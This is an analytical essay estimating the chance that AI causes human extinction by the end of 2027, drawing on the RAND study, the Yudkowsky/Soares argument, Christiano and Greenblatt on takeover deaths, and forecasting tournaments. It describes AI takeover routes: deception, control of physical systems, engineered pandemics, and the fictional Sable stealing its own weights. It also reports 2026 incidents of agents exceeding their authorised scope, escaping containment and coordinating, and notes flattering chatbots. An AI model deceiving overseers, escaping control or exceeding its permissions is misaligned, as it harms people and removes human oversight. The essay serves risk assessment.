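*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to work out whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer led the work, with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove this by examining how AI might use nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. They ignored whether AI would want to kill people, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

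The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusion for each case. The last column of this table follows from how each threat works and does not come from RAND.

| Means | RAND's finding | What would take longest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Famine, over several years |
| Engineered disease | Could not be ruled out, but the team could not tell whether it was likely | Reaching isolated groups |
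| Powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's role was unclear | Making the gases, then waiting for the oceans to warm |

The hypothesis was easy to defend because it would stand unless the team could describe a conclusive route to extinction. Three people might fail to do that even if such a route existed, so it is significant that they called the third case a "potential falsification" of their own hypothesis.

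They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but he finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The second requirement would become easier to meet as robots improve. In a separate paper on robots, RAND warned that combining AGI with mobile, dexterous machines could create serious new vulnerabilities.

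The first requirement, intent, is more controversial. RAND's researchers thought extinction was implausible in all three cases unless somebody intended it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could contribute to extinction without intending to harm people, and *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of an AI that transforms the Earth's environment for its own purposes, indifferent to whether humans survive. But an AI that killed people only as a side effect would have no reason to look for the last survivors, and transforming a planet takes a long time. RAND's claim is therefore much more convincing for the period up to the end of 2027 than for the next hundred years.

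### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team considered what would happen if an AI launched all of them. The explosions could not hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The greater danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. The team thought even the worst case would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

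Climate scientists disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species* cites Xia and colleagues, who estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and less severe effects. Even if the higher estimate is right, around three billion people would survive. According to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but it would badly weaken people's ability to deal with any other threat.

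Past wars also provide some evidence. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits statistical distributions to the share of the world's population that wars killed in each year, then extends them to 100%. One of these is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that deaths exceed a share *x*, once they have exceeded a smaller share *m*, is

P(deaths > x) = (m/x)^α

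The larger α is, the rarer extreme wars are. If *m* is 0.1% of humanity and *x* is everyone, the chance is 1 in 1,000 when α is 1 and one in a billion when α is 3. In the historical data, annual death tolls become rare very quickly above about 0.1% of humanity, so a Pareto distribution fitted to the deadliest years gives an astronomically low chance of extinction. But the results vary greatly with the choice of distribution. Their 95th percentile was about 5%, which the author dismisses as far too high.

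This method has the same weakness as Grilo's mammal record, since it extends a past pattern to a new kind of danger. Only two nuclear bombs have been used in war, both against a country that had none. The physical evidence is stronger. People live in too many places for the existing arsenals to make them all uninhabitable, no matter who or what starts the war.

RAND points out that an attacker could also combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. If two disasters each left one person in 10,000 alive and their effects were unrelated, only about 80 people would survive both. But the effects would probably be related, because a remote community that escaped the first disaster would have a better chance than most of escaping the second.

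### Engineered disease

Disease is the most serious of RAND's three threats for the period before 2028, because it can spread around the world in months.

No natural disease has come close to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* reports that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. Infection contributed to only 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review, knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction.

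Someone designing a pathogen could try to avoid the limits of natural diseases. Vermeer's team thought that engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle they found was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. The AI would then have to infect those communities or kill them in some other way, and the team couldn't determine whether the AI was likely to succeed.

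Specialists disagree widely about this risk. The review cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, at 1 in 30 over the coming century. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 1 in 2,800 for the next thirteen months, thousands of times Grilo's yearly rate. An even spread probably puts too much of the risk in 2027, since biotechnology will be more powerful later in the century. Even so, to call the near-term risk negligible, someone who trusts Ord's figure needs a reason to think that nearly all of the danger comes later, or that nearly all of it falls short of extinction.

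Mirror bacteria, a form of the mirror life in Clymer's takeover story, could be harder to escape. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. They thought such bacteria would probably resist the organisms that normally eat bacteria and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If that is right, isolation might not protect people for long, because the bacteria could establish themselves in the environment and attack food sources too.

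The warning about mirror bacteria weakens the claim that dispersal will always protect humanity, but it matters much less for the risk in 2027. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Even if AI sped up that work as much as it does in Clymer's story, the bacteria would still need time to spread through the world's ecosystems.

### Whether AI has raised the biological risk

AI systems outperform experts on some written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI chatbots, and the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous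 biology questions.

The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that represented the main steps in producing a virus. Of the 77 people with access to AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

AI may still have helped. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), although chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the intermediate steps. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest harmful effect, no effect and a doubling.

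So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Specialists and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. They overestimated what beginners could do and, to a greater degree, how much AI would help.

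The results also concern old models. GPT-5 became available to participants only during the trial, and newer models can complete much longer software tasks. That doesn't prove they can teach laboratory skills, but it would be rash to assume that they help as little as the models of mid-2025 did. But a real attacker would have a harder job than the participants, who were given a working laboratory and all the materials and did not have to combine the separate steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

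People with training may also be a greater worry than beginners, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI sped up trained researchers. Their trial had no group of experts, so it did not measure how much AI would help a state laboratory or a terrorist group with a skilled biologist.

A large increase in the chance of an attack need not mean a large increase in the chance of extinction. Suppose AI raised the chance that someone releases an engineered pandemic by the end of 2027 from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If such a pandemic had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by then, AI would have added about 9 in a billion to the risk of extinction, less than a tenth of Grilo's yearly rate. If the pandemic had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, AI would have added about 9 in a million, roughly 90 times Grilo's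 rate. In both cases, the tenfold rise in the chance of an attack would be a strong reason to improve defences against pandemics.

### Heating the planet

RAND's researchers considered only their third case a true extinction threat. Vermeer doesn't think ordinary climate change would kill everyone, even if AI made it faster, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI secretly arranged for factories to produce enough of them, the Earth could eventually become too hot for anyone to survive.

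Being spread across the world, even to remote islands and research stations, would not protect humans if the whole planet became uninhabitable. However, RAND was unsure how AI would be instrumental in making it uninhabitable. A large industry would have to do the work, and the AI would have to avoid international monitoring in the meantime.

The warming would also be very slow. The factories would need time to make the gases, and the oceans absorb so much heat that the surface warms gradually. Even if carbon dioxide in the air doubled overnight, the planet would warm by only about half a degree in the first year. A far stronger greenhouse effect would warm the planet faster, but producing it would first take an enormous industrial effort. This threat could matter a great deal over a century, but it adds almost nothing to the risk by the end of 2027.

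### An AI that already had control

A month after RAND's study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw public attention to such dangers, published a reply. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND asked how easily each weapon could kill everyone by itself. Someone who wants to take over a country doesn't usually start by killing all its inhabitants. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants.

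On this view, an AI could take control in a similar way, by showing that resistance was hopeless, manipulating people's beliefs or paying them. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". For example, it could order some people to kill others, or have them build weapons under a false pretext. A commenter on the reply points out that the AI would have no reason to hurry, because it could have billions of years.

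RAND's four requirements already include power over physical systems and the ability to persuade people, so one reader's complaint that the reply changed the subject from extinction to loss of control is only partly fair. But RAND treated these as things an AI would need for a particular attack, while the Observatory imagines an AI that has them permanently. That AI could try one method after another, and people might have no way to stop it.

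According to the same comment, past genocides show how easy it is to kill a population once you control it. They show that a government can murder people on a terrible scale, but not that it can find everyone. During Germany's five-year occupation of the Netherlands, about three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered. The rest survived, many of them in hiding. An AI with much better surveillance might find more people, but it would have to search the whole world, including places with no cameras or phones.

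The Observatory's reply is a good argument about long-term risk, but it does little to show that extinction is likely by the end of 2027. Suppose an AI gained control in the middle of 2027 and was certain to kill everyone within ten years, with every month equally likely. The chance of extinction before 2028 would be 5%. If the period were a century instead, the chance would be 0.5%. An AI might act sooner if it saw living humans as a threat, but then it would face the practical obstacles that the Observatory avoids by removing the deadline.

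The AI would also have to gain control first. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, found that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That report predates GPT-6 Astra, so it can't settle what AI will be able to do in 2027. But even the July attack on Hugging Face fell far short of taking over a country.

### Means that nobody has listed

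RAND examined three threats, and the Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to those. A superintelligence might discover a way to kill everyone that no human has thought of, in which case people would not be safe even if every method on a human list were shown to fail.

History gives this argument some support. A list of possible causes of human extinction written in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The warning about mirror bacteria came only in 2024. People keep finding new dangers, so the current list is probably incomplete, and a superintelligence would presumably find new ones faster.

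It is less clear how quickly a discovery could become a working weapon. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945, after one of the largest research projects in history. An AI that made a comparable discovery in the middle of 2027 would have to do the equivalent work about thirteen times as fast to build even one weapon by the end of the year, and it would still need enough weapons to kill everyone.

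Even an unknown weapon would have to reach people in Antarctica, on remote islands and in submarines, or else make the whole planet uninhabitable. Someone or something would have to build it with available materials and energy, and the AI would have to stop people from interfering. One of the Observatory's critics similarly wrote that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that would work.

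It is reasonable to ask for an example of a method that could kill everyone, but nobody should expect a public answer. Anyone who found a convincing one would have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no such method exists. If you initially think there is a 50% chance that one exists, and a 90% chance that it would stay out of public view if it did, then seeing no example should lower your estimate only to about 47%.

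The Observatory admits that calculations can't do much to prove or disprove scenarios of this kind, which it calls an "inherently frustrating property" of the subject. The argument is therefore hard to refute, but it is also hard to use in judging the risk before the end of 2027. That risk depends almost entirely on how long the means would take to work, which nobody can estimate if nobody can describe them.

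If an AI past the point of no return had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an unknown means and killing everyone with it before the deadline, the total risk would be one in 400,000, even using the sceptic's earlier figure of 0.25% for the chance of such an AI. That is 25 times Grilo's yearly rate. Anyone who defends his rate has to be extremely confident that no such means exists or that it would take too long.

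Evidence could support or weaken that confidence even if nobody names a weapon. The argument would be stronger if AI began to produce physical inventions that experts had thought impossible, especially if they went from idea to working device in weeks. Success in mathematics or programming would be weaker evidence, because ideas in those fields need few physical experiments. The argument would be weaker if the best AI systems kept proposing promising designs that then took years to build and test, or if specialists with full access to those systems searched in secret for new threats and found none that could reach isolated groups quickly.

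## Whether advanced AI would kill everyone, and whether people could stop it

An AI that had the means to kill everyone would still need a reason to use them, and it would have to beat the people trying to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would have a reason and would win. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, every person on Earth will die. Their argument has three premises:

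1. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
2. Most of the goals it might have instead are easier to achieve with more resources and fewer threats, so the AI would take what people need to live and remove anyone who could get in its way.
3. In a conflict with humanity, a superintelligence would win.

The argument does not include a date. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on when superintelligence will arrive, and that no existing system worries them. Someone can accept all three premises and still expect humanity to survive 2027, because of the timing argument or the lag.

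Someone who rejects the timing argument needs more than mild doubts about the three premises to call the risk negligible. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a one-in-eight chance of being right. If the chance of AI passing the point of no return by the end of 2027 is 0.25%, the sceptic's figure from earlier, a person would have to give each premise about one chance in 30 to reach Grilo's one in ten million. Yudkowsky's confidence is just as extreme. He once told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which requires more than 99.8% confidence in the average premise.

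### Whether training produces the intended goals

To build a large language model, developers set up a structure of many billions of numbers, and an automatic process called gradient descent adjusts the numbers until the system does well on its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out how the system will behave in a new situation.

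*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, compares this process to the evolution of squirrels. Squirrels bury nuts because they have an urge to, not because they understand winter. Those with the urge survived more winters, and evolution could produce an urge far more easily than an understanding of the seasons. Humans acquired their taste for sugar in a similar way. It used to lead people to nutritious food, but now it leads them to junk food. Evolution selected for reproduction, but it produced creatures that want other things, and those wants helped them reproduce only in the environment where they evolved.

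Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots that flatter their users show the same thing happening in AI. During training, a system that does what is good for people and a system that does whatever earns their approval get much the same rewards, so training can easily produce the wrong one. They also expect training to make AI more determined. A chess program trained to win defends its pieces and sets traps as if it wanted to win, and companies are now training agents to finish long tasks on their own.

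Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers. Developers can pause training, put the system in situations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and change what they reward. They also have to sell useful products and obey the law. The flattery example supports both sides, because training produced a tendency that nobody wanted, but people noticed it. The worst case is a fault that stays hidden until the AI is powerful enough to act on it.

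Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will face that case. They expect methods that worked on an AI people could test safely to fail on one that could kill everyone, because the two systems are in different positions. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus doesn't see why there should be such a sharp break. If AI improves gradually, each generation could help researchers make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus takes these problems seriously, but he finds it hard to rule out an AI that has useful ideas about safety without killing anyone.

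Kraus's gradual process has a good chance of working if superintelligence is twenty years away. But if superintelligence arrives in 2027, researchers will have had few generations of AI to learn from, so the first premise is more likely to be true.

### What an indifferent AI would want

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to hate anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that didn't care about people at all might still kill everyone. It could use the energy in living things, and if it took the sun's energy instead, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to prevent competition, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever.

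People often object that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that cows are still useful, and that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are alive because some people like them. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the book's website, says more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

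Only Soares's point about competition matters much before 2028, because an AI could not wrap the sun in solar collectors or burn the world's forests for fuel within a few months. It might try to stop a rival company from finishing another superintelligence, but it might not have to kill anyone to do that. It could sabotage the company's computers or persuade a government to shut the company down.

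### Takeover without extinction

An AI could defeat humanity and leave people alive. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI could beat the whole world's combined forces, but it defines defeat as an outcome in which people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and only the first of these is extinction. The third premise therefore supports a claim about takeover. Someone who predicts extinction also has to show that the AI would then choose to kill everyone, or would not try to avoid doing so.

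Paul Christiano made the case for survival in a comment under Soares's post. He guessed that by killing everyone, an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference about whether humans lived or died would determine what the AI did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on not killing people they mostly don't care about.

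It is less clear that AI would have even a faint preference for keeping people alive. Christiano and Soares argued about this again under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano's evidence is that humans, the only known example of a highly intelligent mind, care slightly about what weaker creatures want. In Soares's summary of Christiano's argument, the chance that a new kind of mind would also care slightly starts at roughly 50%, and details of human history might reduce it to 10% but couldn't justify 0.1%.

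Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI's caring about humans would protect them only if it cared in precisely the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI that preserves humans but edits them to suit its taste, much as people might edit mosquitoes and parasites out of nature. Other imagined AIs keep people apart to stop them hurting each other, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for the worms. Another grants every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Christiano finds this strained. He argues that anyone trying to help a creature that could talk would ask what it wanted, learn that it didn't want to die, and not kill it.

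Nearly all of these imagined futures are horrible, but people survive in most of them, so they give good reason to fear takeover but only weak reason to expect extinction. Soares would partly disagree, because he counts replacing humans with an improved imitation as killing them. In the same discussion, a commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of cruelty. A cruel AI might also keep people alive, in order to hurt them.

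AI might also spare people as part of a trade. Christiano thinks other civilisations might reward an AI for treating humans well. In some versions of this idea, the parties can never communicate but can predict each other's behaviour. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says people don't have this in mind when they ask why AI wouldn't leave them alone. Relying on any of this would be unwise. A simpler trade matters more in 2027, because an AI would still need human workers.

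Christiano nevertheless puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks indifference is a less likely cause than any of these three:

- Several AIs might fight each other. A delay of a few days costs almost nothing to an AI that already rules the world, but it could cost the war if a rival is growing just as fast. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
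- A fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other way to make sure they were harmless.
- An AI might want something that people can't survive, such as an Earth covered in data centres, or it might just dislike humans.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt gives numbers for most of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of all people to die on average, and he gives human extinction a 25% chance. He finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

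Greenblatt thinks the biggest danger is that AI would build so much industry that the planet became uninhabitable. Like Christiano, he thinks sparing people would be a very small sacrifice for the AI, probably a delay of less than a month. He gives an 85% chance that AI would have at least a small motive to spare them. If it does, he sees about a 20% chance that the motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs, or never gets around to something it cares about so little. He therefore puts the chance that a small motive exists and saves people from this danger at roughly 70% (85% × 80% = 68%). After adjusting for the possibility that AI would care much more about people or would not want to expand quickly, and for cases where many people die but some survive, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industry.

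The table gives his three routes to extinction. The last column is not his. It applies the deadline to each route.

| Route to extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate | Could it be complete by the end of 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | Almost certainly not, because the factories and robots don't exist |
| The AI actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them | 4% | Only if it could reach everyone within months |
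| The AI kills people to gain or keep power | 5% | Possibly, but it would have little reason to hunt down isolated survivors |

These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. He counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. His definition of death also includes changing people's minds without their consent so drastically that they are effectively different people. So the figure for literal deaths by the end of 2027 must be much lower.

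Without industrial expansion, Greenblatt's chance of extinction given a takeover falls to about 9%. If one in twenty of those extinctions were complete by the end of 2027, the chance of extinction by then, given a takeover, would be about 0.45%, or one in 220. The one in twenty is only an illustration, but it shows how much the deadline can lower Greenblatt's estimate without contradicting his view of AI. The result is still too high for Grilo. Combined with the sceptic's 0.25% for AI past the point of no return, it would fit his total only if such an AI had less than a 1% chance of taking over before 2028.

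The deadline also makes the largest disagreement about Greenblatt's notes less important. Greenblatt gives AI an 85% chance of caring at least slightly about people, but a commenter thought the chance was no more than 10% to 15%. If the commenter is right, AI's concern for people would save them from industrial expansion only about 12% of the time, and extinction would become the most likely result of a takeover. But that extinction would come from industry that AI could not build by the end of 2027, so the risk before then would hardly change.

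Greenblatt expects a less powerful AI to kill a larger share of people in a takeover, because it would be harder for it to secure control without doing so. An AI that took over in 2027 would probably be one of the weakest systems capable of it. A very high death toll is therefore more likely than in a later takeover, but such an AI would also have more difficulty finding and killing everyone.

### Whether people could stop it

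Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so an AI might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody else understood. In their book, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world.

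Kraus reads the story as a list of chances to stop Sable. Its developer does no serious safety testing and ignores a clear warning sign when the AI begins to think in a language its interpreters can't follow. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's hacking on people. A plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thinks better security at AI companies and laboratories would have made each step harder for Sable. Developers could also use cheap, fast language models to check a more powerful AI's memory and messages for signs of plotting.

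Sable's route is only an example, and a superintelligence that found one route blocked could look for another. But every obstacle would slow it down, and an AI trying to kill everyone by the end of 2027 would have very little time to spare. A failed attempt would also alert people. As a commenter under Soares's post points out, the first AI that tries to wipe out humanity may not be able to do it. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait until it was more confident of winning. Failed attempts could still be disastrous, and Greenblatt includes them among the ways many people might die.

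Vitalik Buterin thinks the cleaner air, rapid testing and stronger immunity he proposes in his response to *AI 2027* would stop even measles from spreading. But he says that defences like these would protect the world only under three conditions:

- The leading AI must not control every police force and security service. Buterin thinks this could go either way, depending on whether governments build their own systems or all rely on the same supplier.
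- It must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. He expects defenders to win this contest in the end, because software developers with good AI could find the bugs before they released a program.
- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. He wants people to have an AI of their own, loyal to them, that checks what a more powerful AI tells them. He would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, since protecting everyone in time would be very difficult.

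But the defenders' AIs might change sides. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if nobody knows how to give AI the right goals, nobody can ensure that any of these systems stays loyal, and the systems could cooperate with one another and exclude humans. Buterin's defence therefore depends on whether the first premise is true, because if training usually fails, it will usually fail for the defenders' AIs too. Kraus answers that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent a conspiracy on that scale.

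Buterin admits that, in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find many weaknesses. He also thinks defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead. The leading companies were still close together in November 2026, but one could pull ahead within months if its AI began to speed up its own development much more than its rivals' AI did.

### What AI agents did in 2026

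Until 2026, people in this dispute had only analogies and stories to argue from. That year, agents from several AI developers acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Across these incidents, agents kept going when nobody wanted them to, coordinated with one another, and escaped environments meant to contain them.

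This is real evidence for the first premise, because the developers did not intend their agents to attack other organisations and training did not prevent it. The agents' coordination also weakens Buterin's argument, since a world defended by many AIs is safer only if they don't all cooperate with the attacker. Agents working together on a task is still very different from rival companies' systems conspiring against their owners, but we can no longer assume that separate agents will keep each other in check.

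The failures of containment also undermine part of Grilo's estimate. He divides the mammal base rate by ten on the grounds that humans tightly control AI development, which is hard to defend after 2026. Without that step, his method gives a risk of one in a million a year, which is still very small.

None of the incidents shows that an AI wanted to kill people or could have done so. An agent can break rules because it is intent on finishing a task, with no plans for humanity. Suppose someone thought there was a 1% chance that current training methods would lead to an AI that wanted everyone dead. If incidents like these are twice as likely in that case as otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 2%. The incidents should change a person's confidence in containment much more, because they tested containment directly.

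They are also evidence against a world like Sable's, in which nobody suspects AI. People discovered that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI briefly paused some of its training. However, the agents were not superintelligent. A more capable system with hostile goals would have good reason to behave well until it expected to win, and would be better at hiding what it had done.

Meanwhile, developers continued to rate the risk from misalignment as low in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. METR had agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. These ratings are compatible with the incidents because an AI would need both harmful goals and enough ability to act on them to cause a catastrophe, and a model can behave badly on a network without being able to overpower anyone.

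But "low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in ten million, and those fall on opposite sides of this dispute. The developers are also assessing their own products and have a commercial interest in the result. Each card covers one particular model, and nobody has yet built the AI most likely to threaten everyone's survival in 2027. The ratings are therefore fairly good evidence about the models people were using in December 2026, but much weaker evidence about a successor that arrives the following summer.

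## What forecasters and insiders say about the window

Forecasters and AI researchers have published many estimates of the danger from AI, but very few cover human extinction by the end of 2027. Most have a later deadline or concern a different disaster, so a reader has to convert them before comparing them with Grilo's one in ten million a year.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a direct forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of various global disasters. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, and the other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or disease. Over four stages they discussed the questions in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The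 institute gave prizes for good explanations.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
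| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Extinction" here included a fall in population to below 5,000.

The superforecasters' 0.0001% is one in a million. Spread evenly over the eight years to 2030, it comes to about one in eight million a year. Grilo's rate is far from Colbourn's but very close to this estimate from the typical superforecaster in 2022. The AI experts' 0.02% is one in 5,000, or 200 times higher. Over thirteen months, an even spread gives about one in 7 million for the superforecasters and one in 37,000 for the experts. Both chances would roughly double if the two groups expected all the risk to fall after 2026.

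Numbers this small are imprecise, even as a record of what people believed. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 were 10 in a million from nuclear war, 4 in a million from natural causes other than disease, and 1 in a million from AI. These add up to 15 in a million, but the median for all causes was 100 in a million. Disease can hardly explain the gap, because they put its risk at only 120 in a million for the whole period to 2100. Medians from separate questions don't have to add up, but this mismatch is large.

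The forecasts also rise steeply for later dates. The superforecasters thought AI was less likely than natural disasters to cause extinction by 2030, but almost 90 times as likely as them to do so by 2100. Their estimate for AI by 2050 is 300 times their estimate for 2030, although the period is only three and a half times as long. Their estimate for 2030 was low mostly because they thought dangerous AI would come later.

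They also expected an early disaster to leave more survivors than a later one. They considered extinction one-hundredth as likely as a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2030, and about one-sixth as likely by 2100.

### The reasons they gave

The teams' written explanations mainly concerned timing and survival, the same two arguments that Colbourn asked Grilo about.

The sceptics wrote that further progress might need new breakthroughs and that people had a poor record of predicting advanced AI. Others answered that recent progress had been faster than predicted. The sceptics also argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. More worried participants listed nanobots, engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains as possible methods,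 and said that an AI might need to succeed only once. Some participants thought people would see giving AI control of critical systems as too risky, while others expected the gains in efficiency to be irresistible.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. The median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

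So most superforecasters were relying on the survival argument for the century as a whole. Even if AGI came, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. They were still far less confident of survival than Grilo. The institute also asked them about a world in which the economy grew by at least 15% in a single year by 2070, and they again gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Grilo's figure was 0.01%, given growth of 30% by 2027. His deadline was much closer, which explains at least some of the difference.

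The 1% can be combined with more recent views about timing. The illustrative chances of AI passing the point of no return by the end of 2027 were 0.25% for a sceptic and 6% for someone who expects rapid progress. Multiplying each by 1% gives one in 40,000 and one in 1,700. The superforecasters allowed at least thirty years for extinction to follow, which makes these results too high, but AI past the point of no return is more dangerous than AGI, which may make them too low. They still show how much the superforecasters' one in a million depended on AGI being far away, which was a safer assumption in 2022 than it is now.

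### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its short-range questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters were far less worried than the AI experts about extinction by 2030, but their general accuracy as a group gives no reason to prefer their view.

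Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. According to a computer-generated summary on the Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. That weakens the superforecasters' case on timing, but it is much less informative about survival, because someone can misjudge how soon a computer will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about how many people would survive a pandemic.

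There were signs of this problem by 2023. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run to cost about $35 million by 2024, while a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. He also quoted Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI. McCluskey said he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. When the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most did not want to change their forecasts.

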